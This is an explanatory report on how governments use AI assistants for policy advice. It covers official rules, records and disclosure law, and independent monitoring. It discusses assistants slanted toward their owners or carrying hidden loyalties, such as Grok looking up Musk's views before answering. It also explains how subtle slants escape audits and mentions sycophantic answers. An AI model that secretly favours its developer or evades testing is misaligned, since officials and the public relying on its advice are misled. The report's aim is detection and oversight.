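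No one has publicly identified a secret loyalty in an assistant that a government uses. If audits tend to miss such loyalties, the lack of known cases isn't very strong evidence that there are none. But a conspiracy inside a large company is hard to keep secret, and most developers have more to gain from selling a useful product than from secretly slanting one.

In July 2025, journalists noticed that the newly released Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. This is the nearest example so far of an assistant loyal to its owner, and the search was visible in the model's displayed reasoning. xAI said that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model looked up what the company or Musk had said and tried to match it. If that is right, a model can defer to its owner without anyone planning it, and officials should watch for this as well as for conspiracies.

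Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers is useful even if audits fail, because a secret loyalty built into one company's models would affect only the people who used them.

### How far the usual reassurances go

Users noticed Grok's worst behaviour within hours, and this is good evidence that gross slant doesn't last. Small slants are much harder to find. Suppose a tester asks an honest and a slanted version of an assistant about close policy choices, and they favour lighter regulation in shares p and q of their answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs roughly this many answers from each version:

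n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If the honest version of an assistant favours lighter regulation half the time and the slanted one does so 90% of the time, a tester needs only 17 answers from each to tell them apart. If the slanted one does so only 55% of the time, the tester needs about 1,560 from each. A computer can collect that many quickly, but a minister will never see that many. The tester also has to pick the right subject and find an honest version for comparison, which may not exist. Most known cases of steering are clumsy, perhaps because steering is difficult, but also because outsiders would not have found the subtle ones.

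The risk of being caught and losing customers around the world should also deter companies from slanting advice to governments, but Grok's history suggests that the penalty can be small. Hickok reports that xAI signed an 18-month deal in September 2025, two months after the "MechaHitler" episode, to supply Grok to federal agencies for $0.42 each. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* lists the Treasury and the health department among its later users, but adds that Grok has struggled to win over federal workers. Grok's reputation seems to have mattered more to the staff than to the people who signed the contracts. A slant that nobody detects also won't harm a company's reputation, and concern for reputation may even encourage a slant that the paying customer likes.

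Comparing rival assistants can reveal influence on one of them. Brookings could identify Grok's move to the right partly because the other mainstream chatbots had not moved with it. Comparison works best for detecting influence by a single owner or developer. It works less well when a government presses all its suppliers in the same direction, or when several assistants retrieve the same web pages. Because models share some leanings, agreement between two products is also weak evidence of neutrality. When two assistants disagree, the official still has to find out which one is wrong, or whether both are.

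The most attractive reply is that an assistant can make a leader less dependent on a few human gatekeepers. A president whose aides are frightened, or a minister whose officials offer one sensible option and two silly ones, may have more to fear from those people than from a software company that usually doesn't know what decision is coming and may not care about it. Even a slightly biased assistant could reveal an option that a private secretary had hidden.

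This is a strong argument for giving leaders an extra source of advice, but a much weaker one for letting it replace the others. A leader who relies only on an assistant replaces gatekeepers he can question, overrule and dismiss with people who can influence the assistant's answers, whom he will probably never meet and who may be influencing other leaders at the same time. If his private secretary drafts with the same assistant, the leader is still exposed to the influence of both the secretary and those people. He gains most by asking the secretary and the assistant separately, then asking each about points that only the other raised.

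## Rules on officials' use of AI assistants

Most governments with official assistants have given staff rules for using them. The earliest rules mainly guarded against leaks, and current rules still protect a department's secrets much better than they protect a minister from slanted or incomplete advice.

### How the British rules changed

The Cabinet Office issued Britain's first guidance to civil servants on using generative AI in 2023. According to UKAuthority's *Civil servants told to use generative AI with caution*, the guidance barred them from entering sensitive or personal data into public chatbots, and told them to consider how a tool would use their question and how a credible answer could mislead them. The guidance also ruled out using a chatbot to draft a paper on a new policy, because the official would have to enter the unannounced position. Under the UK government's *Guidance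 to civil servants on use of generative AI*, anyone who used the output was to cite the tool in a footnote.

The guidance therefore largely prevented officials from drafting new policy with AI, but only to protect secrets. That reason no longer applies once a department buys an assistant that keeps its data safe, although the assistant may influence the draft as much as a public chatbot would have.

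The AI Playbook (UK government, February 2025) sets out ten principles for the public sector. Under it, people must validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced, departments should avoid fully automating significant decisions, and staff should make clear when they have used AI to create content. Much of the Playbook is for teams that buy or build AI systems. For a policy official who wants to know whether Copilot may draft the options in a submission, the main guidance is to check the output and follow the department's own policy.

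It isn't clear whether the Playbook still applies. In March 2026 a peer asked what guidance civil servants had on drafting policy advice with AI. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said that the AI Knowledge Hub, a website launched in May 2025, "supersedes" the Playbook, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the UK government's *How-tos and resources*, a page on the Hub, describes its contents as complementing and updating the Playbook, and the Hub's pages on governance, law and security are still drafts taken from it. Lloyd added that more than 221,000 civil servants had taken part in AI training, which covered drafting advice. On accuracy, she pointed to large-scale pilots. Pilots can be used to estimate how often a tool makes mistakes, but not to tell whether a particular submission to a minister is accurate.

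In September 2026 the UK government published a draft guide of under 600 words, "Using AI ethically and sustainably". Tom's Hardware's *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots* reports that staff were to choose lighter models and use as few prompts as possible. Staff also had to declare their use of AI, according to Punto Informatico's *Non dire grazie all'AI, lo chiede anche il Governo UK*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had the guide changed within days because he thought it discouraged adoption. The new version puts more emphasis on responsible use, according to Koopman's *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (2026). Staff must check for inaccuracy, bias and unfairness, protect sensitive information and use the systems their department provides.

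Dropping the advice on saving energy may have improved the guide. A smaller model can be a worse adviser, and an official who keeps prompts to a minimum won't rephrase a question to see whether the answer changes. But a minister whose job includes promoting AI had the rules rewritten in about a week. Guidance that ministers can change so easily offers little protection against a minister who wants officials to rely on an assistant more than they think wise.

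### Ireland's bans on AI-written documents

Ireland's government published guidelines for the whole public service in 2025 and left departments to write their own policies. These policies differ a good deal, according to ministers' answers to Ged Nash, a Labour member of parliament, reported by The Irish Times. The Department of Finance bars staff from using AI to generate parliamentary answers, ministerial speeches or memos for Government, the papers on which the Irish cabinet bases its decisions. The foreign affairs and agriculture departments have similar bans. Transport forbids AI in drafting parliamentary answers but allows it for first drafts of some other official documents. Enterprise lets staff use it for research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", while Health requires an approved business case before any official use.

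These are the clearest limits on drafting in any of the six systems compared here, and they cover the cabinet's own papers. But they mostly govern who writes the text. The Department of Public Expenditure gives all its staff Copilot Chat and allows them to use AI for initial background research, though not to generate text for a memo. An official there could ask Copilot for the main options and write them up personally without breaking any rule, even though Copilot's answer would have determined what the cabinet considered.

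The bans also do not cover legislators' questions. Irish legislators can write theirs with AI, and parliament has changed how they submit them to ease the resulting pressure, according to The Journal's *Oireachtas officials had to overhaul the system for TDs to ask questions* (2026).

### Six sets of rules compared

In the United States, the White House budget office, OMB, issued two memoranda in April 2025. The first requires each agency to write its own policy on generative AI. Its stricter requirements, including testing before use, monitoring and human oversight, apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI used for a briefing note would rarely qualify, because the agency could say the decision rested on the official's judgement. Under the second memorandum, which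 covers purchasing, contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent, and should make it easier to change supplier.

Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency and the European Commission issued guidance on generative AI in 2023. Canada and Australia have since added to theirs. The Commission told its staff never to copy a public chatbot's output directly into public documents, especially legally binding ones.

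| Government | Tools allowed | What staff may enter | Limits on drafting | Checks and disclosure | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Systems the department provides | Sensitive information only where the department permits it | No general ban | Check for errors and bias; make AI-created content clear | Departments |
| United States | Tools the agency approves | Set by each agency | No general ban in OMB's memoranda | Testing and human oversight for high-impact uses | Agencies' chief AI officers, who report to OMB |
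| Ireland | Varies by department | Varies by department | Several departments ban AI-generated parliamentary answers, speeches and cabinet memos | Human review; the children's department requires disclosure | Departments |
| Canada | Tools the department allows | Nothing personal or sensitive in tools the government does not manage | No general ban | Review output; tell readers when AI produced content | Departments, under Treasury Board policy |
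| Australia | Tools the agency allows | Nothing classified, personal or otherwise sensitive in public tools | No general ban | Staff must be able to explain and justify their advice | Agencies, through designated officials |
| European Commission | Its own GPT@EC; public tools with restrictions | Only public, non-personal information in public tools | No direct copying from public tools into public documents | Check for errors, bias and copyright problems | The Commission's management |

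One weakness in enforcement everywhere is that the department wanting to save time with an assistant usually also decides whether its staff use it properly.

### Four risks

The rules are meant to prevent four kinds of harm, and they are strictest about data leakage. An official can follow an instruction not to paste a confidential paper into a public chatbot, and software can often detect a breach.

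All six tell staff to check an assistant's output for false content. This works well for a reference or a figure but less well for a summary of documents the official has not read.

The rules on unfair decisions mostly protect individuals. They include the American rules on high-impact AI, Canada's directive on automated decisions about people, and Britain's framework on data and AI ethics. These apply to decisions on asylum claims or benefit payments, but rarely to advice on whether to raise a tax.

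The rules include a few sentences on how AI can influence an official's own judgement. Defra's *Ethics* tells staff at Britain's environment department, "Do not treat AI as an authority." Irish enterprise officials must make their own value judgements. The UK government's Playbook warns that the wording of a prompt can introduce bias and that users may attend to an AI's recommendations selectively, but it treats both as problems of fairness.

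Canada's guide goes furthest, warning public servants that relying too much on AI can interfere with their judgement and advising them to form their own views before asking it for ideas or recommendations. The researcher Mor Naaman does something similar, writing down his thoughts before consulting a chatbot. Canada's advice is more useful than telling people to be sceptical, since recognising a chatbot's slant did little to protect participants in the budget experiment. Nobody has tested the advice on officials, though, and a manager can't tell whether an official followed it unless the official wrote down their view first.

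This imbalance is partly excusable, because a leak may leave a log entry and an invented study can embarrass a minister, while a changed judgement usually leaves nothing to investigate. A rule against being influenced would also be impossible to enforce. But a department could require drafters to list the options before opening the assistant and save the list with the file.

### Bans on DeepSeek and other products

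Some governments have banned particular assistants, most often DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025. The following month, Australia removed it from government systems, which it judged necessary because the chatbot posed an unacceptable security risk. Canada restricted it on government mobile devices over concerns about how it collected and kept personal data, and Taiwan barred its agencies from using it for fear that information would leak abroad.

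India's finance ministry told staff in January 2025 to avoid ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers. The New Indian Express' *No specific prohibition on use of AI-based tools by depts* reports that the ministry was worried about confidential information reaching outside servers, a concern that applies to American and Chinese companies alike. The personnel ministry later told parliament that there was no general ban on such tools and that it kept no data on officials' use of them.

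The stated reasons for the DeepSeek bans were about the information officials might give away, and hardly at all about the advice they might get. This limits how much the bans can protect officials from slanted advice. DeepSeek releases many of its models openly, so a department could run one on its own computers and send nothing to China, but the model would still have its leanings, for example on Taiwan. A ban on DeepSeek's app also doesn't address leanings in American or French assistants. Governments worried about slanted advice need to test the answers of every assistant they use.

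### Whether officials follow the rules

In January 2026 Politico reported the best-known American breach of these precautions. Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's civilian networks, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were marked "for official use only" but not classified, and automated security systems flagged the uploads.

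Most staff in his department could not open ChatGPT at the time, but Gottumukkala, a senior official, had asked for and received an exception. A CISA spokeswoman said that his use was authorised, short-term and limited. If so, he broke no rule by opening ChatGPT, and the dispute is about whether his permission covered those files. The alerts worked because software can recognise a marked document leaving a network, but no similar alert exists for an answer that changes an official's mind.

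An Irish case shows that it can be hard to tell whether human review is working. Mark Ward, a member of parliament, noticed odd language in replies from South Dublin County Council and asked whether it used AI. He told parliament the council said 25 staff had access to AI and used it to generate content, including responses to elected members. The Echo's *We do not use 'AI' to generate automated responses* reports that the council denies sending automated responses and says that staff deal with every query and a manager approves each reply. Ward said some replies made no sense, but these accounts could all be true because a busy manager can approve a bad letter.

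Surveys of unapproved use, such as the Thomson Reuters study mentioned earlier, probably underestimate it, because respondents may not want to admit breaking a rule. A method called randomised response could give a better estimate. Each official privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If p is the true share of officials who have used an unapproved tool, then

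share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5p

p = 2 × share answering yes − 1

If 65% answer yes, about 30% have used such a tool, but no single "yes" proves that the person who gave it has. The coin makes the estimate less precise, so the survey needs more people. A government with thousands of staff could easily survey enough of them, and could survey its senior officials separately if it had enough of them.

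### Ministers, advisers and presidents

Ministers, whose judgement matters most, are the least clearly bound by these rules. Britain's guidance is addressed to civil servants, which should include special advisers because they are temporary civil servants. Ministers answer instead to the Ministerial Code, which the prime minister enforces. In reply to a question, the Scottish Government (2025) said it had sent officials and ministers no guidance about ChatGPT since New Scientist published Peter Kyle's prompts. It added that its existing guidance was available to "all staff", which leaves unclear whether it covers ministers.

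Presidents are even freer. OMB's memoranda apply to agencies, and the president is not an agency. OMB also works for the president, who could have the memoranda withdrawn. Nothing in them would have stopped Donald Trump from questioning Grok with Elon Musk in the room. The South Korean presidential office has its own limits on generative AI, but they did not stop Lee Jae Myung from publishing Gemini's answer.

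There is a case for this freedom, since voters choose leaders for their judgement and prime ministers can already consult any friends they like. A ban on chatbots would also be almost impossible to enforce against someone with a phone. It would be easier to defend a narrower rule that let leaders ask whatever they liked, provided that they kept secrets out of public tools and showed their private office any exchange that bore on a decision. The office could then ask the question again in different words and look for what the first answer had left out.

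### What a responsible human can catch

Nearly all the rules rely on a person remaining responsible, but they differ on who that is. The UK government's Playbook makes the public organisation responsible for any output or decision. The government's newer guide tells civil servants, "You are responsible for any content or decisions you make using AI," as Koopman reports. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* says only that responsibility lies with people rather than AI systems.

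A rule that officials are responsible for work they produce with AI is worth having because it stops them from blaming the software, gives the public someone to complain to and encourages people to check before they sign. Ebba Busch herself had to apologise when an AI tool invented a quotation in her speech.

But making officials responsible for a mistake does not enable them to see it. If four officials approve a submission in turn, and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing an invented reference, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the assistant instead left a workable option out of a consultation summary, all four will miss it unless at least one of them reads the original responses or already knows about the option. Adding a fifth official who knows only what is in the summary would not help.

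A slanted argument poses a similar problem, because it can change an official's judgement even if the official checks every fact and sincerely adopts the conclusion. If the slant came from a hidden instruction or the model's training, the drafter would still be responsible under the rules, while the people who caused it might be unknown. Departments that rely on human responsibility therefore have to give the responsible person the original documents, time to read them and another source of advice.

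### The CRAFT principles

Fourie and colleagues, at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, propose rules written specifically for policymaking. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

Control means that policymakers decide what to use a model for, can still work without it, and choose the model and its infrastructure themselves instead of accepting a supplier's defaults. Rigour means that they treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources and expert judgement. Accountability means that a specific person answers for each decision the model contributed to. Fairness means that officials ask at every stage whom or what the model may have under-represented, then look for it elsewhere. Transparency means that they state where and how they used the model, in more detail if it contributed to the substance than if it only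 tidied the language.

Fairness adds the most to the government rules, because checking for it means looking for what is missing. Checking the earlier consultation summary for accuracy would not reveal that the two charities' proposal was missing, but asking which groups were absent might. Officials still have to know where to look, which is hardest when the subject is unfamiliar.

The transparency principle also improves on a bare "AI-assisted" label. In their own paper, Fourie and colleagues disclose that they used a model to help collect and synthesise sources, to criticise key parts, to draft the summary table and to help with the final edit. A minister who received a submission with a similar note would know to ask how the drafter had chosen the sources.

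CRAFT has no principle about sycophancy, and an official could follow all five of its principles while asking leading questions. There is no evidence yet that the principles improve advice. A department could test this in a trial like the one proposed earlier, giving the CRAFT principles to half of the officials who use the assistant and the department's ordinary guidance to the other half.

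## Records, disclosure and independent testing

Holding officials responsible for their use of chatbots works better if somebody can later see their questions and the answers they got. Outsiders rarely can, and the main exception is Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history. The steps that led to its release help show what records people can and can't obtain under British law.

### How the Kyle request succeeded

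On 14 January 2025 Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist writing for New Scientist, asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full history of Kyle's ChatGPT account. OpenAI lets users export their history, so the material was easy to obtain. Stokel-Walker argued that the history was government data, even if the account was Kyle's own, because Kyle had spoken publicly about using ChatGPT as technology secretary.

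The department refused the request on 11 February because of the cost, as DSIT's *Response* (2025) explains. The Freedom of Information Act covers only information that a public body holds, and the department did not hold Kyle's private conversations on the same account. Officials would have had to convert a technical data file into readable text and then separate the official conversations from the private ones. They estimated that this would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work, the limit above which a central government department may refuse a request.

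In its refusal letter, DSIT also suggested that Stokel-Walker ask only for a plain text copy of the prompts and answers from Kyle's official role, which it could take from a simpler file in the same export. The narrower request is dated the same day, and on 11 March DSIT released seven prompts with ChatGPT's full answers. The department still had to separate official conversations from private ones to answer the narrower request, so the technical file presumably accounted for most of the original estimate.

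johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts* attributes the release to Kyle's use of a government device, but the department's letters don't mention a device. Its test was whether a conversation concerned official business, so a minister can't avoid the law simply by using a personal account. The department also applied that test itself, and nobody outside could check the conversations it left out.

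Other people soon tested the precedent with their own requests, and DSIT answered several on 10 April. One person had asked for ChatGPT conversations by any of its ministers since July 2024. DSIT replied that no minister except Kyle had used ChatGPT in an official capacity. Another had asked for four junior ministers' official prompts to ChatGPT "and other generative AI systems". DSIT confirmed that it held such information but refused the request as vexatious, a legal category that includes overly burdensome requests. If both replies are accurate, at least one of the four had used an assistant other than ChatGPT for official work.

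A third request covered only conversations through government email accounts between December 2024 and mid-March 2025, and DSIT held none. Kyle's released conversations must therefore have predated December 2024 or come from an account under another address. Small differences in wording led to a disclosure, a refusal and a reply that nothing existed. A requester probably has the best chance of disclosure by naming one minister, covering every AI tool and asking only about official use.

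A tribunal can overturn a public authority's refusal to disclose information. One did so in 2026, in a case not known to involve AI, after the authority had rejected a request as "vexatious" (Irwin Mitchell, *Key FOI developments from 2025*, 2026).

### What British and Irish law can miss

In June 2025 somebody asked the Scottish Government for its special advisers' conversations with chatbots since January. The government replied that it held none because the advisers had confirmed that they did not use AI for government business (Scottish Government, *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation*, 2025). This may well be true, but the reply mentions no search of their accounts. An adviser who used a chatbot for research on a personal phone and considered that private could honestly have given the same answer.

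Lawyers at Mason Hayes & Curran think Ireland's Freedom of Information Act could cover officials' chatbot conversations, wherever they are stored. They say the conversation must relate to official business and the public body must have a legal right to obtain it (Law Society of Ireland, *FOI act could cover use of AI tools*, 2025). A department can obtain records from an assistant it pays for, but it may have to rely on a minister to hand over those from a private account.

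Deleted chats are even harder to recover. In Britain, destroying information to defeat a request is a crime only after somebody has made the request, so an official who clears the chat history every Friday, before anyone requests it, does not break that law.

Conversations that are kept may still be exempt from disclosure. British departments can withhold information about the formulation of government policy unless the public interest favours releasing it. This exemption could cover the most revealing chats, such as one in which a minister compares ways to raise a tax. Kyle mostly asked for definitions and advice about publicity, so his case hardly tested the exemption.

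Searches are another gap in disclosure. Earlier requests for ministers' search histories failed on the grounds that a search creates no new information, according to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*. The distinction between searching and asking a chatbot is becoming harder to defend because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) points out that these answers disappear when the user closes the page. A minister who typed Kyle's question about small businesses into Google might get much the same list and leave no copy of it.

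AI may also make departments slower to answer requests about AI. Practitioners have told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the British law, that requests written with AI can be very long and harder to understand. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that such requests may explain why many public bodies received more requests in 2025. Some AI-assisted requests cite invented case law, according to Burges Salmon's *Dealing with AI-assisted FOIA requests*. An overloaded department has more reason to reject later requests as burdensome.

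### American records law

In the United States, the Federal Records Act covers agencies, and the Presidential Records Act covers the president and his closest staff. On 21 August 2026, the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which explains how that act applies to chatbots.

Using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Prompts are likely to be records if staff save them in an agency system and either share them with colleagues or use them for official purposes beyond personal convenience. Answers are likely to be records if staff save them and use them for official business. Research answers that nobody uses and logs that an employee keeps only as a reminder probably aren't records. Each agency makes these judgements for itself.

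Suppose a deputy secretary asks Claude on an ordinary web account which of two options to recommend, follows its answer and saves nothing. NARA treats reliance on information in a decision as one sign that the information is a federal record. But it also considers that an agency has not necessarily "received" text that remains only on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude, so the agency could conclude that it has no record of the advice.

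Agencies can also quickly destroy some chats that do count as records. NARA's schedules allow them to delete an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If an official uses a chat to draft a memo, the agency may be able to delete the chat and keep only the memo. A historian could then read the memo's recommendation without learning that a chatbot had suggested it.

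The law on presidential records is in dispute. For some 200 years presidents could do as they liked with their papers. Conflicts with Richard Nixon led Congress to pass the Presidential Records Act in 1978, which made official papers the property of the United States. In April 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the act was unconstitutional, according to *House Democrats Litigation Task Force Submits Amicus Brief Defending Watergate Era Law*. The White House also adopted a new record-keeping policy, which Senate Democrats warned could let the administration "unlawfully destroy important records", according to Bruggeman and Charalambous (2026) in *Senate Democrats press White House over loosened record-keeping policy*.

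Historians and a watchdog group sued. *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that John Bates, a federal judge appointed by George W. Bush, ruled against the administration. *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) describes the appeal hearing on 16 October, where judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his papers would end. The appeals court is not known to have ruled since.

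Even if the act survives, the public will have to wait to see any chats. People can start requesting a president's records five years after he leaves office, and he can close confidential exchanges with his advisers for up to 12 years. Congress passed the act long before chatbots existed and did not say whether one could count as an adviser.

### The demand for White House chats

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to President Trump about his reported conversation with Grok. They demanded that he and his staff keep the prompts they had entered into chatbots for official purposes, along with the answers. According to MeriTalk, they wrote that this was "not optional." The letter names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok.

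They also asked for a closed-door briefing by 5pm on 11 November, on ten subjects according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026). These included:

- how the White House keeps chatbot records, including those on commercial platforms outside its own systems;
- whether suppliers can read, keep or train on what staff type;
- what limits apply to classified information, and how the White House monitors staff use;
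- any past failures to keep records or protect information;
- Trump's own use of chatbots, including any in the presence of people from outside the government, such as Elon Musk.

The last item matters because nobody has said publicly whose account Trump used. If Musk typed the questions on his own phone, a search of White House accounts would find nothing. The copy might belong to Musk or be on the servers of the company he controls.

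A White House official told Politico that "the White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. But the administration maintains that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional, so it could believe this statement and still keep few records. The official didn't say whether a record of the Grok conversation exists.

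There is no public sign that the White House gave the briefing by 11 November or released any chats. A closed briefing might leave no public trace, but Raskin and Garcia would have had strong reason to announce a refusal or an interesting answer.

As members of the minority, the two could ask for records but needed the majority's help to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands. The elections of 3 November could not change this immediately, because the new House does not sit until January 2027. Before the vote, Politico expected the pair to lead the two committees if Democrats won the House, according to UNN's *Congress members demand that Trump preserve correspondence with artificial intelligence*. A committee chair can normally issue subpoenas, but a president can fight one in court for years, and a subpoena can't recover a deleted chat.

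Lawmakers can also ask the supplier to preserve records. In October 2025, Garcia and another Democrat asked the heads of X and Truth Social to preserve the administration's private messages, according to the Office of Congressman Suhas Subramanyam (*Congressman Suhas Subramanyam and Ranking Member Robert Garcia Investigate*, 2025). A similar request to xAI could protect a copy of the Grok conversation outside the White House's control, if the company still has one and chooses to cooperate.

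### What a chat log cannot show

Even an outsider who obtains all of an official's exchanges with an AI assistant, as nearly happened with Kyle, may be unable to tell whether the advice was biased. After listing ten reasons why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, ChatGPT suggested remedies to Kyle, then technology secretary, that included government grants, training and "collaborations with tech companies". The last suggestion could reflect a bias towards technology companies, since one of them makes ChatGPT, but any consultant might have suggested the same thing.

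The log isn't enough to judge whether the answer was slanted, because it contains only one answer to one question. Judging slant requires knowing what the assistant would have answered on other occasions, with different wording or without any hidden instructions. The release also omits the date of the conversation and the version of ChatGPT, so nobody can repeat the conversation properly.

Personalisation makes it even harder to reconstruct an answer. Metaxa and Engler point out that many assistants now store a user's job, preferences and earlier conversations. A minister who has spent months complaining to a chatbot about regulation may not get the same answer as a tester with a new account. A useful log would therefore also contain the model's version, its system prompt, anything the assistant had stored about the user and any documents it retrieved.

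### Asking the same questions every week

Researchers can't put new questions to last year's version of an assistant. For this reason, Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Alex Engler, a former White House official, want continuous monitoring instead of occasional audits. This would mean asking many models a fixed set of questions every day or week and keeping the answers, so that anyone could later see when they changed.

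Metaxa and Engler's system, AI Watchman, tests AI models each week with questions on hundreds of politically or socially important subjects. Early results suggest that GPT-4.1 began to refuse more questions about Israel in August 2025. A month later, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, then returned to its earlier rate within a week. OpenAI may have made these changes deliberately, but Metaxa and Engler accept that their data can't prove it.

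Chance is another possible explanation. If a monitor tracks 300 subjects each week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about 15 will appear to change every week even when nothing has changed. Some of these false alarms will probably coincide with events in the news. Researchers can correct for the number of subjects, or they can check a sudden change by immediately asking more questions about it, though they have little time to do this if the change disappears after a week.

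The cost is a serious obstacle. Metaxa and Engler found that a monitor should repeat each question 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. With 300 questions, 20 repeats and five models, that comes to

300 × 20 × 5 × 52 = 1,560,000 answers a year

in one language. By the sample-size formula applied earlier to slanted assistants, 20 answers before and 20 after a change would reliably reveal a model that had gone from favouring lighter regulation half the time to favouring it about 88% of the time. They would usually miss a change to 55%. But combining all 300 questions gives 6,000 answers a week from each model, enough to find an average shift of about three percentage points if most of the answers move in the same direction. Monitoring is therefore better at detecting a small slant across many subjects than a small slant on one.

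Refusals are also much easier to measure than slant, because measuring slant requires someone to judge what a fair answer would contain. Testing public chatbots doesn't show how a department's own assistant behaves with its own system prompt, filters and files. The department would have to run the test questions itself or give outside testers access to the assistant.

Companies could also resist testing. Metaxa and Engler fear that some will threaten researchers with legal action, as social media companies have done, and they want legislators to protect people who test models in the public interest. They also ask companies to make testing cheaper. This would give a company credible evidence of its fairness, but the company could also end up paying for tests that bring it bad publicity.

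### Change notices, audits and registers

Testers would know when to retest an assistant if its supplier gave notice of changes to its model or instructions. Metaxa and Engler find that companies often announce new models but are inconsistent about disclosing changes to system prompts. xAI has published Grok's prompts since May 2025, so anyone can follow changes to them, but not changes made through training. A government could require its suppliers to report both kinds of change before they take effect. Suppliers adjust their products constantly, so the department would need to rerun a standard set of questions after each notice.

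Contracts can also give governments a right to audit. American agencies may ask for system prompts, and the GSA clause in force since 19 October lets the government test models for ideological content. The clause is too new for a lack of published findings to mean much. Its main weakness is that the government, as the customer, runs the tests, so the case for an auditor outside the chain of command applies too.

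Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments publish a description of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The description includes the tool's purpose, its data and the people responsible for it. A minister's own use of ChatGPT falls outside the standard, and a general assistant that helps staff draft advice might too.

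American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. The National Archives (NARA) lists its use of Google's Gemini to help staff summarise and draft, with a short description and current status. Outsiders can learn from such an entry which company's product to ask about, and a complete set of entries would help them count how many agencies depend on the same model. But the inventories rely on what agencies report about themselves, and they don't include the assistants' answers, so they can't show whether those answers are slanted.

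### Private deliberation

Officials have a good reason to want some privacy, because they need to consider bad ideas to reject them. A minister who asks what would happen if the government cancelled a railway may not intend to cancel it. According to The Guardian, Tony Blair complained that Britain's information law risked stopping frank discussion between ministers and officials. The Trump administration similarly argues that the Presidential Records Act could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president.

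The argument for keeping advice confidential is weaker for chatbots than for people. A civil servant may soften a warning for fear that it will appear in a newspaper, but a chatbot has no career to protect. Only the official's side of the conversation needs privacy. The mockery that followed Kyle's question about podcasts gave other ministers a reason to ask chatbots less, or to ask on a secret account. Rules that require everything to be published quickly could therefore lead to worse records.

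A government can keep a record without publishing it at once. John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, told NPR that he and other members of George W. Bush's staff sometimes consulted Bill Clinton's papers to learn what Clinton and foreign leaders had told each other. A new government could likewise need to know that its predecessor's policy on a border dispute began with a chatbot's mistaken account of a treaty. It couldn't find that out if the chats hadn't been kept.

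A government could keep official chats automatically and give an independent auditor confidential access to them. The auditor would select real prompts, remove names and secrets, and submit each one many times to the department's assistant and to another developer's. The auditor would also try neutral wordings of the prompts. This would test the questions officials actually ask, which a public monitor has to guess. The auditor could publish the patterns without revealing what any minister was considering. Individual chats could be published after a fixed period, with exceptions for secrets that were still sensitive.

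Such an auditor would still miss chats on private accounts. Departments could reduce the number missed by providing an assistant good enough that ministers want to use it, and by having private offices save any outside chat that bears on a decision. An official determined to hide a conversation could still do so, as officials always could by making a private phone call.
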